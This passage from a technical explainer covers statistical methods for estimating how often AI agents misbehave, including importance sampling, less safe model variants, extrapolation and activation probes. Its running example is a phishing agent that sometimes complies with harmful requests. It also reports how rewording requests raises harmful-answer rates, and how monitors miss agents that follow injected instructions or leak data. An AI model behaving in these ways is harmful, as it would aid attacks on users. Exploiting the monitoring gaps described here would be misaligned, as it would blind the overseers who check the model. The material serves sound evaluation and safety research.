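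The last term averages zero, because the expected change is zero whatever qₜ is. When the remaining terms are added up over the episode, everything cancels except the first and last squares. Since q_T is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its average is p. So

E[ Σₜ (qₜ₊₁ − qₜ)² ] = E[q_T²] − p² = p(1 − p)

This is the variance of the outcome. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2021), Augenblick and Rabin prove the same result for a person who updates beliefs rationally, and use it to test whether forecasters change their minds too much.

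For the request that the phishing agent accepts in 30% of runs, there are three paths:

| Continuation rate | Share of runs | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 → 0 | 50% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 → 0.6 → 1 | 30% | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| 0.3 → 0.6 → 0 | 20% | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 |

The average is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.21, which equals 0.3 × 0.7. The identity also shows that the assessment contributes 0.09 of the 0.21 and the later decision 0.12 on average, so the assessment resolves 43% of the variance and the decision 57%.

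### Why one path is not enough

An evaluator who saw only the first path would set p(1 − p) equal to 0.09 and conclude that p was 0.1 or 0.9. The third path gives 0.45, which matches no behaviour rate, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. Even an evaluator who knew the exact average could not tell a rate of 0.3 from one of 0.7.

The sum can also be tiny when the outcome was very uncertain. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he starts with a 50% chance and avoids a gaffe for 500 days, his chance rises by about 0.001 a day, and the squared changes add up to only about 0.0005. An agent with a small chance of breaking a rule at every step would produce the same kind of path in any episode where it broke none.

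An evaluator who knew the continuation rate at every step would already know the behaviour rate, because it is the first value in the sequence. If the readings start later, their squared changes reflect only the uncertainty remaining at that point. This makes the identity more useful for checking step-by-step estimates over many episodes, and for finding where in an episode the uncertainty is resolved, than for estimating a rate from one episode. The identity holds only if the episodes are not selected by outcome. In the example, a collection of only compliant runs would give 0.25 instead of 0.21.

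### Why the estimates have to be calibrated

Random error in the estimates inflates the sum of squared changes, because squaring makes errors in either direction positive. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.3 for 100 steps and an evaluator estimates it from 100 fresh completions at each step. Sampling error adds about 2 × 0.21 / 100 = 0.0042 per change, or 0.42 in total, which is twice the correct total of 0.21 for the whole episode. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting the completions at each point into two independent halves and multiplying the changes measured in each half, instead of squaring a single estimate of the change.

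Calibration at each step is not sufficient either. Suppose the behaviour rate is 0.5 and a probe reads 0.5 at the start of every run. After the first step, it correctly reads 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the rest. At the second step, its snapshot no longer contains that information, so it reads 0.5 in every run again. All three readings are calibrated, but the squared changes up to the final outcome add up to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.57 instead of the correct 0.25. The AUROC of Bulut's probe fell sharply within the first 16 tokens, which suggests that real probes lose information in this way.

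A model's stated beliefs are an unreliable guide to when the outcome becomes settled. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports that as models reason, their beliefs shift predictably in favour of what they believed at the start. The true share of continuations that reach a given outcome cannot shift predictably, because its current value equals its expected value after the next step.

An evaluator can use the identity to reject a set of estimates, but agreement with it is weak evidence that the estimates are good. A predictor that output 0.3 at every step until the phishing agent acted would have a squared change of 0.49 in the 30% of runs where the agent complied and 0.09 in the rest. These average 0.21, as the identity requires, even though the predictor's estimates gave no information about how any run was going.

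## How much evaluation cost can single-episode estimates save?

In published tests, estimates that take little compute have cut the number of runs or labels needed for a given precision by roughly 13 to 60%. None of those tests used an activation probe, and training one can easily use more resources than it saves.

### The price of precision

If a behaviour has rate p, an estimate from n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). For a 95% margin of error of m, an evaluator therefore needs about

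n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate of 0.5 takes 97 runs for a margin of error of 10 percentage points and 1,068 for a margin of 3. Halving the margin always takes four times as many runs.

In *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot at a cost of $3.76 to $12.53 per episode, depending on the set-up. At $5 per episode, running a single task 97 times would cost $485, and running it 1,068 times would cost $5,340.

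The formula relies on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* against such error bars for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation is worst for rates near 0 or 1. For example, if the behaviour doesn't occur in any of 20 runs, putting the observed rate into the formula gives a margin of zero, but the Wilson interval extends to 16%.

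### How much agents' scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents in 12 set-ups, ten times on each of 500 software tasks, for a total of 60,000 episodes. Within each set-up, the share of tasks solved in one pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that an evaluator needs 9 passes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and 36 passes for a difference of 1 point. Comparing two agents on 500 tasks would then take 9,000 or 36,000 episodes. Their episodes averaged about 430,000 tokens.

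Scores on a single task can vary far more. One *SaaS-Bench* task required agents to process an expense claim across three business applications, with partial credit for completed steps. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Qwen would look much better than Gemini from the first runs alone and much worse from the third. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time, so its repeat runs added very little.

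This variation is often concentrated in some of the tasks. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Two agents that Bjarnason and colleagues describe in detail had mixed results over five runs on 27% and 37% of tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the consistency of outcomes across repeated runs was 0.86 overall but 0.73 on the least reliable task.

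Repeating a task whose outcome never changes adds no information. An evaluator who knew which tasks were stable could skip repeating them, so an estimate that takes little compute could be useful even if it only identified the stable tasks.

### New tasks or more repeats?

An evaluator may only want the average rate over some kind of task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of that average for n randomly drawn tasks with K runs each:

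(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

Adding tasks reduces both terms of the variance, but repeating tasks reduces only the term for chance within a task. For a fixed number of episodes, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends using as many different tasks as possible and repeating them only when no new ones are left. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running every task twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Using the same number of episodes to run twice as many tasks once each would halve the variance.

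Repeats help more when comparing two models on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out. Wang, who splits test variance much as Miller's formula does, found that random variation between answers to the same question usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions. For a typical pair of models on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison of single runs can detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers that threshold to 2 to 4 points.

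Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to avoid repeated runs. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the chances of a correct one are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature 0 turns each chance into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for one run per question at temperature 1, but repeats can no longer reduce it. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, temperature 0 also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

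### Choosing which tasks to repeat

If the observed pass rates of the 32 AgentLens cases were their true rates, screening could halve the variance of the average score without adding runs. The 160 runs needed to test every case five times would instead test each of the 16 unstable cases ten times.

Wang and colleagues did something similar with 42 robot tasks. After eight rounds of trial runs, they selected the 23 tasks with the most variable scores. Their final test runs those tasks four times and the other 19 once, for 111 episodes. Its overall score varied less than that of a 126-episode test that ran every task three times. They used the same eight rounds to choose the tasks and to calculate the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller in new runs. Each round also placed the objects differently, so part of the variation came from changes in the input.

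Using early results to decide which tasks to repeat can bias the estimate. Suppose an evaluator runs every task five times, adds five more runs only where the results were mixed, and then averages all the runs of each task. If the true rate of a behaviour on a task is 10%, there is a 59% chance that it doesn't occur in the first five runs, and the evaluator then stops and records 0%. On average, the recorded rate for such a task is 7%. If the behaviour is harmful, this makes the model look safer than it is.

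An evaluator who chooses the number of runs with a probe that reads only the input avoids this bias.

### Giving more runs to uncertain tasks

Screening either repeats a task or doesn't. A more refined rule, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, gives each task a number of runs proportional to

√(p(1 − p))

This is 0.5 for a rate of 50%, 0.3 for 10% and about 0.1 for 1%. The first task should therefore get about five times as many runs as the last. Compared with equal numbers of runs, the variance of the average score is multiplied by

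(average of √(p(1 − p)))² / average of p(1 − p)

For the AgentLens cases, this factor is 0.495, barely better than the 0.5 from simply leaving out the stable cases. If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor is 0.925, so even perfect knowledge of every rate would save only 7%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from recognising tasks with rates close to 0 or 1, while telling 40% from 60% hardly matters. Signals such as token certainty are suited to this, because Zhou and colleagues found token certainty better at separating extreme cases than at ranking the ones in between.

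Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, tested this kind of allocation without any single-episode estimate. They used six Qwen models and 18 sets of problems, with 1,024 answers per problem to establish the true rates. Their method has four steps:

1. Run every task the same small number of times.
2. Estimate each task's variance, using the results of all tasks as a prior. A task that passed every early run then still has an estimated variance above zero.
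3. Divide the remaining runs according to those estimates, with at least one new run for every task.
4. Combine the early and later averages with weights fixed in advance, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

This reduced the variance by 12.8% compared with equal allocation when tasks had an average of 8 runs each, and by 33.6% with 64 runs per task. Perfect knowledge of the rates would have reduced it by about 60% in both cases, so a single-episode estimate could add at most the difference. When Shen and colleagues used only each task's own early results, without a prior, the reduction was at most 8.5%.

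The method also takes extra time, because the later runs depend on the early ones. At 8 runs per task, it was slower than giving every task enough extra runs to reach about the same precision, but it was faster from 16 runs per task upwards.

Neyman allocation minimises the error of the average score, so it gives few runs to tasks where the behaviour's rate is close to zero, even if the behaviour would do the most harm on one of those tasks.

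### Correcting a cheap score

Sometimes there are too many tasks to run each even once. An evaluator can then compute a cheap score for all of them, run a random subset, and use the subset to correct the score:

estimated average rate = average score over all tasks + average of (outcome − score) over the subset

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) calls the correction a "rectifier".

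Suppose a probe predicts an average compliance rate of 30% across 10,000 phishing requests. The evaluator runs the agent on a random 500 of them. The agent complies with 16%, while the probe's average prediction for the same 500 was 31%. The corrected estimate is 30% + (16% − 31%) = 15%. This removes the probe's 15-point overestimate and adjusts for the sample's predicted compliance being slightly higher than the full set's.

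The estimate is unbiased however poor the score is, because the average score of a random subset equals, in expectation, the average score over all tasks. These two averages cancel in expectation, leaving the average outcome. Suppose there are three tasks with rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the evaluator can measure only one, chosen at random. A good score predicts 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a bad one predicts 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The table shows the estimated average rate for each task the evaluator might choose.

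| Task measured | No score | Good score | Bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Rate 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rate 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The estimates in each column average 0.5, the correct answer. They are all close to 0.5 with the good score, but more spread out with the bad score than with no score. An evaluator should therefore use the subset to check that the score is related to the outcomes.

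### How large the saving can be

If ρ is the correlation between scores computed from the input and the true rates, and each task in the subset runs once, the correction reduces the variance by at most

ρ² × variance between tasks / total variance

When rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the total variance lies between tasks, so a perfect score would save a third of the runs. A score with a correlation of 0.64, about what Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probes reached for two Qwen models, would save only 14%. The same correlation would save about 31% on the coding tasks in Srinivasan and colleagues' data, where about three quarters of the variance lies between tasks.

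Another model's results may be a better score than a probe's output. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between two models' success rates on coding tasks, which would correspond to a saving of about 55%. If the other model's results are already public, they are free and require no access to activations, though they are a less reliable guide to misconduct.

The score itself may cost something. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the condition under which it is worth using. If a score costs c and an outcome costs C, then the score's mean squared error against the outcomes must be below

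C / (C + c) × variance of the outcomes

Reading one snapshot from a prompt takes so little compute compared with running a long agent episode that the fraction is close to 1. If the score instead requires the first third of an episode, the fraction is 0.75.

In one of their tests, the task was to estimate how often GPT-4's answers beat those of Claude 2.1. The cheap score was a small model's prediction, and the outcome was the majority of ten judgements by a larger model. The method also requested the larger model's judgement more often where the small model was unsure. It reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues had trained the small model and tuned the method on comparisons between other chatbots. When they tuned the method on the first 200 examples instead, the improvement was smaller. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024)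 reports a more modest gain on one set of tasks, with confidence intervals 85% as wide as those from trusted labels alone, equivalent to about 28% fewer labels by the square-root rule.

Choosing uncertain tasks more often is risky because a mistake on a task that seemed certain gets a very large weight. To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator has to divide each correction by the probability of choosing that task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two methods with such weights did no better than choosing questions at random. They had more success using a smaller model's semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers per question from that model, grouped the questions by entropy, and drew questions at random within each group, taking more from groups where the answers differed in meaning. This saved an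 average of 22.9% of expert labels for the larger model's answers, not counting the compute needed to generate the small model's ten answers to every question.

### When a probe pays for itself

The number of evaluations before a probe has paid for its training runs is

cost of training runs / (share of runs saved × cost of one evaluation)

Suppose an episode costs $5, an evaluation without the probe takes 1,000 episodes, and the probe saves 30% of them, or $1,500 per evaluation. The table shows the break-even point for a probe trained on 800 tasks, the number Lugoloobi and colleagues used for training and validation.

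| Runs per training task | Training episodes | Cost | Evaluations to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40,000 | $200,000 | 134 |
| 5 | 4,000 | $20,000 | 14 |
| 1 | 800 | $4,000 | 3 |

The last row is too optimistic, because a probe trained on one run per task would probably be less accurate than the probes in the other rows. None of the rows includes the runs needed to test the probe. The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same. A probe that takes 14 evaluations to break even will lose money if the developer replaces the model after ten. Using the same probe to choose between models for everyday work would spread its cost over more uses.

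Simple screening can also use more episodes up front than it later saves. Wang and colleagues' robot test used 15 fewer episodes than running every task three times, but their eight rounds of trial runs took 336 episodes at one reasoning setting alone. At 15 episodes saved per evaluation, it would take 23 evaluations to make up for the trial runs, and the study compared only 19 configurations. The true saving may be larger, because the smaller test was also more precise.

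The runs used to train the probe can also be used to estimate the average rate directly. Running 800 randomly chosen tasks once each gives that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. If that is precise enough, there is no reason to train the probe.

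## Can one episode reveal a rare dangerous behaviour?

One episode can reveal a rare dangerous behaviour only by luck. If the behaviour occurs, the evaluator learns that it is possible, but an alarming transcript found by searching is weak evidence of how common it is. If the behaviour does not occur, almost any low rate remains possible. Several recent methods can estimate rates of 1 in 10,000 or lower with far fewer runs than ordinary testing, because they use token probabilities as well as outputs. They still take hundreds of runs or queries, and a probe on one activation snapshot cannot yet replace them.

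### How many clean runs it takes

If a behaviour has rate p, the chance that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate left is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is one-sided because an evaluator who has seen no failures only needs to know how high the rate could be. One clean run rules out only rates above 95%. To rule out a compliance rate of 1 in 10,000 for the phishing agent, the evaluator needs about 30,000 clean runs, which would cost $150,000 at $5 each. If one of the runs is a failure, the bound rises from about 3 / n to about 4.7 / n, and the evaluator needs about 47,000 runs.

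| Rate | Clean runs needed to rule it out | Expected occurrences in a million uses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Even after 30,000 clean runs, the agent could still comply about 100 times in a million uses, and actual use can be much heavier than that. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response, there would be about 2,500 bad responses a day.

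### What 10,000 samples turned up

In the ICML paper *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single run can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around refusals. For each request, they took one greedy response and 10,000 samples at temperature 1, and used a classifier to judge which responses were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

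| Model | One greedy run | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy run found 5 problem requests out of 313, while repeated sampling found more than 230. The difference in temperature could explain part of the gap.

Classifier mistakes also matter more as the number of samples grows. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to draw a harmful answer even from a model that never gave one. The result for Olmo suggests mistakes are rarer than that. If they were equally likely for every request and model, their rate could be at most about 1 in 50,000, which would account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

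### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it samples from a less safe variant of the model, in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability of response y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the variant, and let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. Then

behaviour rate = E[ h(y) · p(y) / q(y) ]

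where the average is over responses from the variant. From n such responses, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Each response y from the variant is weighted by p(y) / q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. If the variant gives a response 5,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as 1/5,000 of an occurrence.

Suppose the phishing agent can comply in only two ways, each with one fixed text. It either calls the request a security test before complying or complies without comment. The table gives the probabilities for the original agent and two possible variants.

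| Response | Original | Even variant | Uneven variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, calling it a test | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Complies without comment | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.499 |
| Declines | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The even variant makes both kinds of compliance 5,000 times as common, so each compliant run has a weight of 0.0002. In 100 runs the variant complies about 50 times, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The standard error is 10% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need a million runs to be that precise.

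The uneven variant complies just as often, but almost always without comment. Complying without comment has a weight of only 0.00004, while complying and calling the request a test has a weight of 0.08. In 90% of evaluations with 100 runs, the agent never calls the request a test, and the estimate is about 0.00002, five times too low. If it does so once, the estimate is about 0.0008, eight times too high. The estimates are correct on average, although nearly all of them are far from the true value.

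### When the estimate can be trusted

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two requirements for a good variant. Let r be the share of the variant's runs that show the behaviour, and let D measure how unevenly the variant amplifies the different ways it can happen. The variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

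(1 − r + D) / (n r)

In the example, r is 0.5 for both variants, but D is 0 for the even one and about 319 for the uneven one. The uneven variant therefore needs about 640 times as many runs for the same precision. That is still only a sixteenth as many as ordinary sampling needs, so a small sample can give a poor estimate even when the average saving is large.

The evaluator cannot reliably detect the problem from the sample. In most evaluations with the uneven variant, all the harmful responses have the same weight, so the estimate looks stable. Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights cannot show whether the variant is missing other ways the behaviour can arise. Semantic entropy similarly misses meanings that never appear in the sample.

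The variant must also be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. If it can't produce some of them, the estimate will be too low no matter how many runs the evaluator does.

Estimation is harder for long episodes because a response's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each token. If those probabilities differ by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens.

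### How much it saves

Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts, and importance sampling had a larger advantage where the behaviour was rarer.

They checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which will miss a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 about 37% of the time. They excluded requests for which none of these samples showed the behaviour. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are far too low for these samples to confirm. The tests also covered only single responses from models that do not reason before answering. Applying the method to an agent would require weights for whole episodes and a realistic simulation of the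 user.

Liu and colleagues later tested the same estimator with 1,024 samples on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over five repetitions, its estimates differed from the reference rates by 31%, 44% and 129%, while those from their own method differed by 14%, 16% and 26%. But these behaviours were not very rare, with rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% of those rates, so the comparison does not show that either method was worth using at those rates.

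Yang and colleagues report larger gains in efficiency for much rarer events. They studied simple events, such as whether certain tokens appear in the output, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events with probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, their version of importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute needed to prepare the variant. Once the variant was ready, each estimate for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took only 128 samples. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of those estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

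### Small changes in wording

Even a precise estimate for one request may be of little use for predicting the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

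Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 samples per request, the same model gave at least one harmful answer to 11 of 100 requests in their original wording. That number rose to 61 when the researchers replaced each request with the rewording that had the highest estimated rate of harmful answers. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave in use therefore needs estimates for many inputs.

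### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Another approach also uses a less safe variant but replaces the weights with a trend line. It blends the two models' token scores,

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × variant's score

so that α = 1 gives the original model and α = 0 the variant. The evaluator measures how often the blended model complies at several values of α where compliance is common enough to observe. In tests, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly along a straight line as α rose, as long as the rate was below 50%. Extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate for the original model. If the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, the estimate for the original is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

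The main test used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that it had declined 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 runs. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. It still needed 10 runs at each value of α to find where to start the line, and between 13 and 100 runs at each value used to fit the line.

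The saving applies to AUROC, so it does not show that the estimated rates are accurate. The straight line was observed only in one small model and one variant of it, and no theory guarantees that it continues to α = 1 or holds for other models and behaviours.

The line will be misleading if the variant fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original agent complies without comment once in 100,000 runs, and complies while calling the request a test once in a million. If only the second kind of compliance becomes more common in the variant, it will account for almost all of the measured rates, and the line will give an estimate of about 1 in a million for the original agent, whose true rate is 11 in a million.

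### From tested queries to untested ones

Deployed models also receive queries that no evaluator has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst of these queries will be. They call a query's behaviour rate its elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a test set of 1,000 queries will probably not include the worst query in 100,000.

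Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and the researchers assume the Gumbel distribution.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
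4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the straight-line assumption it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for the highest probability is therefore about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

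Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, put to two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the measured value 72% of the time, or 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

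In most of these tests, the researchers wrote one harmful answer in advance and calculated its probability, which takes a single forward pass per query. This can measure a probability of one in a billion without sampling, but the probability of one answer is only a lower bound on the full behaviour rate. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query instead, and the forecasts of the worst query remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

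The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes in the queries, and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude.

### Early attempts to extrapolate from activations

Activations can contain information about outputs that never appear in a sample. Wu and Hilton (2024) showed this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one to four layers. They ran the models at temperature 0 and estimated how often a random input would produce a particular token. The true rates ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model at most 65,536 times.

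One of their methods splits each activation snapshot into two parts and combines parts from different snapshots, which turns 65,536 snapshots into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent. The method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling over the inputs generally did better.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports weaknesses in both methods. Importance sampling over inputs often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and so returns zero, while combining snapshots tends to overestimate rare probabilities. The paper introduces another activation-based method, which was more accurate in most of the models tested when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more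 heavily, the snapshot method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage.

These studies measured chance over random inputs, not over resamples of one input. They also used thousands of snapshots per estimate.

### Why a probe has so little to learn from

To estimate a rare behaviour's rate from one snapshot, a probe has to learn what distinguishes inputs with a rate of 1 in 10,000 from those with a rate of zero. Yang and colleagues explain that this is hard because the ideal score for a partly finished episode is its continuation rate. Before the first token, that is the behaviour rate itself, so computing the score means solving the original problem. Learning the score from ordinary runs is slow because few of them show the behaviour.

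Probes can sometimes detect a behaviour after training on only a few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers with between 1 and 10 positives. Using many more negatives than positives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), instead of equal numbers, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. Adding positives written by another model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Larger models generally needed fewer examples.

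Those tasks were much easier than forecasting a rare behaviour. The spam probes classified emails that already existed, and the honesty probes read activations from answers the model had already given. Half the test examples were positive. The benefit of extra negatives also did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages.

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, collecting even ten positives takes about 100,000 ordinary runs. Those runs would be enough to estimate the average rate without a probe, with a relative standard error of about 32%. An evaluator could collect positives faster from a less safe variant of the model, but the probe might then learn to recognise the variant's activations and miss the original model's failures.

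A single snapshot may also contain too little information. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) used probes to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final response would be harmful. The average AUROC was 0.72 when the probe used only the last token and 0.925 when it used the whole reasoning text.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose that the phishing agent complies in 1 in 10,000 episodes, and that a probe flags 90% of those episodes and 1% of the rest. In a million episodes, the agent complies 100 times, and the probe flags 90 of these. It also flags 9,999 episodes in which the agent declines, so only 0.9% of the alarms are real. For a behaviour rate r, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

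share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

To make half the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common the behaviour is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for an attack detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of alarms are real, but this falls to 8.3% if only 0.1% of interactions are attacks.

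An evaluator who only wants the rate does not need to know which alarms are real. If the probe flags a share a of all episodes, then

r = (a − f) / (d − f)

In the example, a is 1.0089% and f is 1%, which gives the correct rate, r, of 0.01%. But if the evaluator believed the false-alarm rate, f, was 1.01%, the estimate of r would be negative. It would take roughly 100 million harmless episodes to measure f precisely enough to estimate r to within about 10%. A million ordinary runs would measure r directly with the same precision.

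### Thresholds and probabilities outside the training range

An evaluator also needs evidence that the false-alarm rate is tiny. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that the arithmetic is the same as for the rule of three. If none of 59 independent harmless cases sets off the alarm, its false-alarm rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases, as many as it takes to rule out the behaviour itself at that rate.

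Even much looser limits on false alarms cause problems. Gao trained probes to predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, but their rates on new cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao considers 38 positive cases too few to settle how well such probes work.

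Checking an episode repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent checks will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect when an agent is about to leak data. With the threshold set so that about 5% of ordinary episodes raised an alarm, the probe caught only about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak.

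Thresholds may also stop working when the inputs change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

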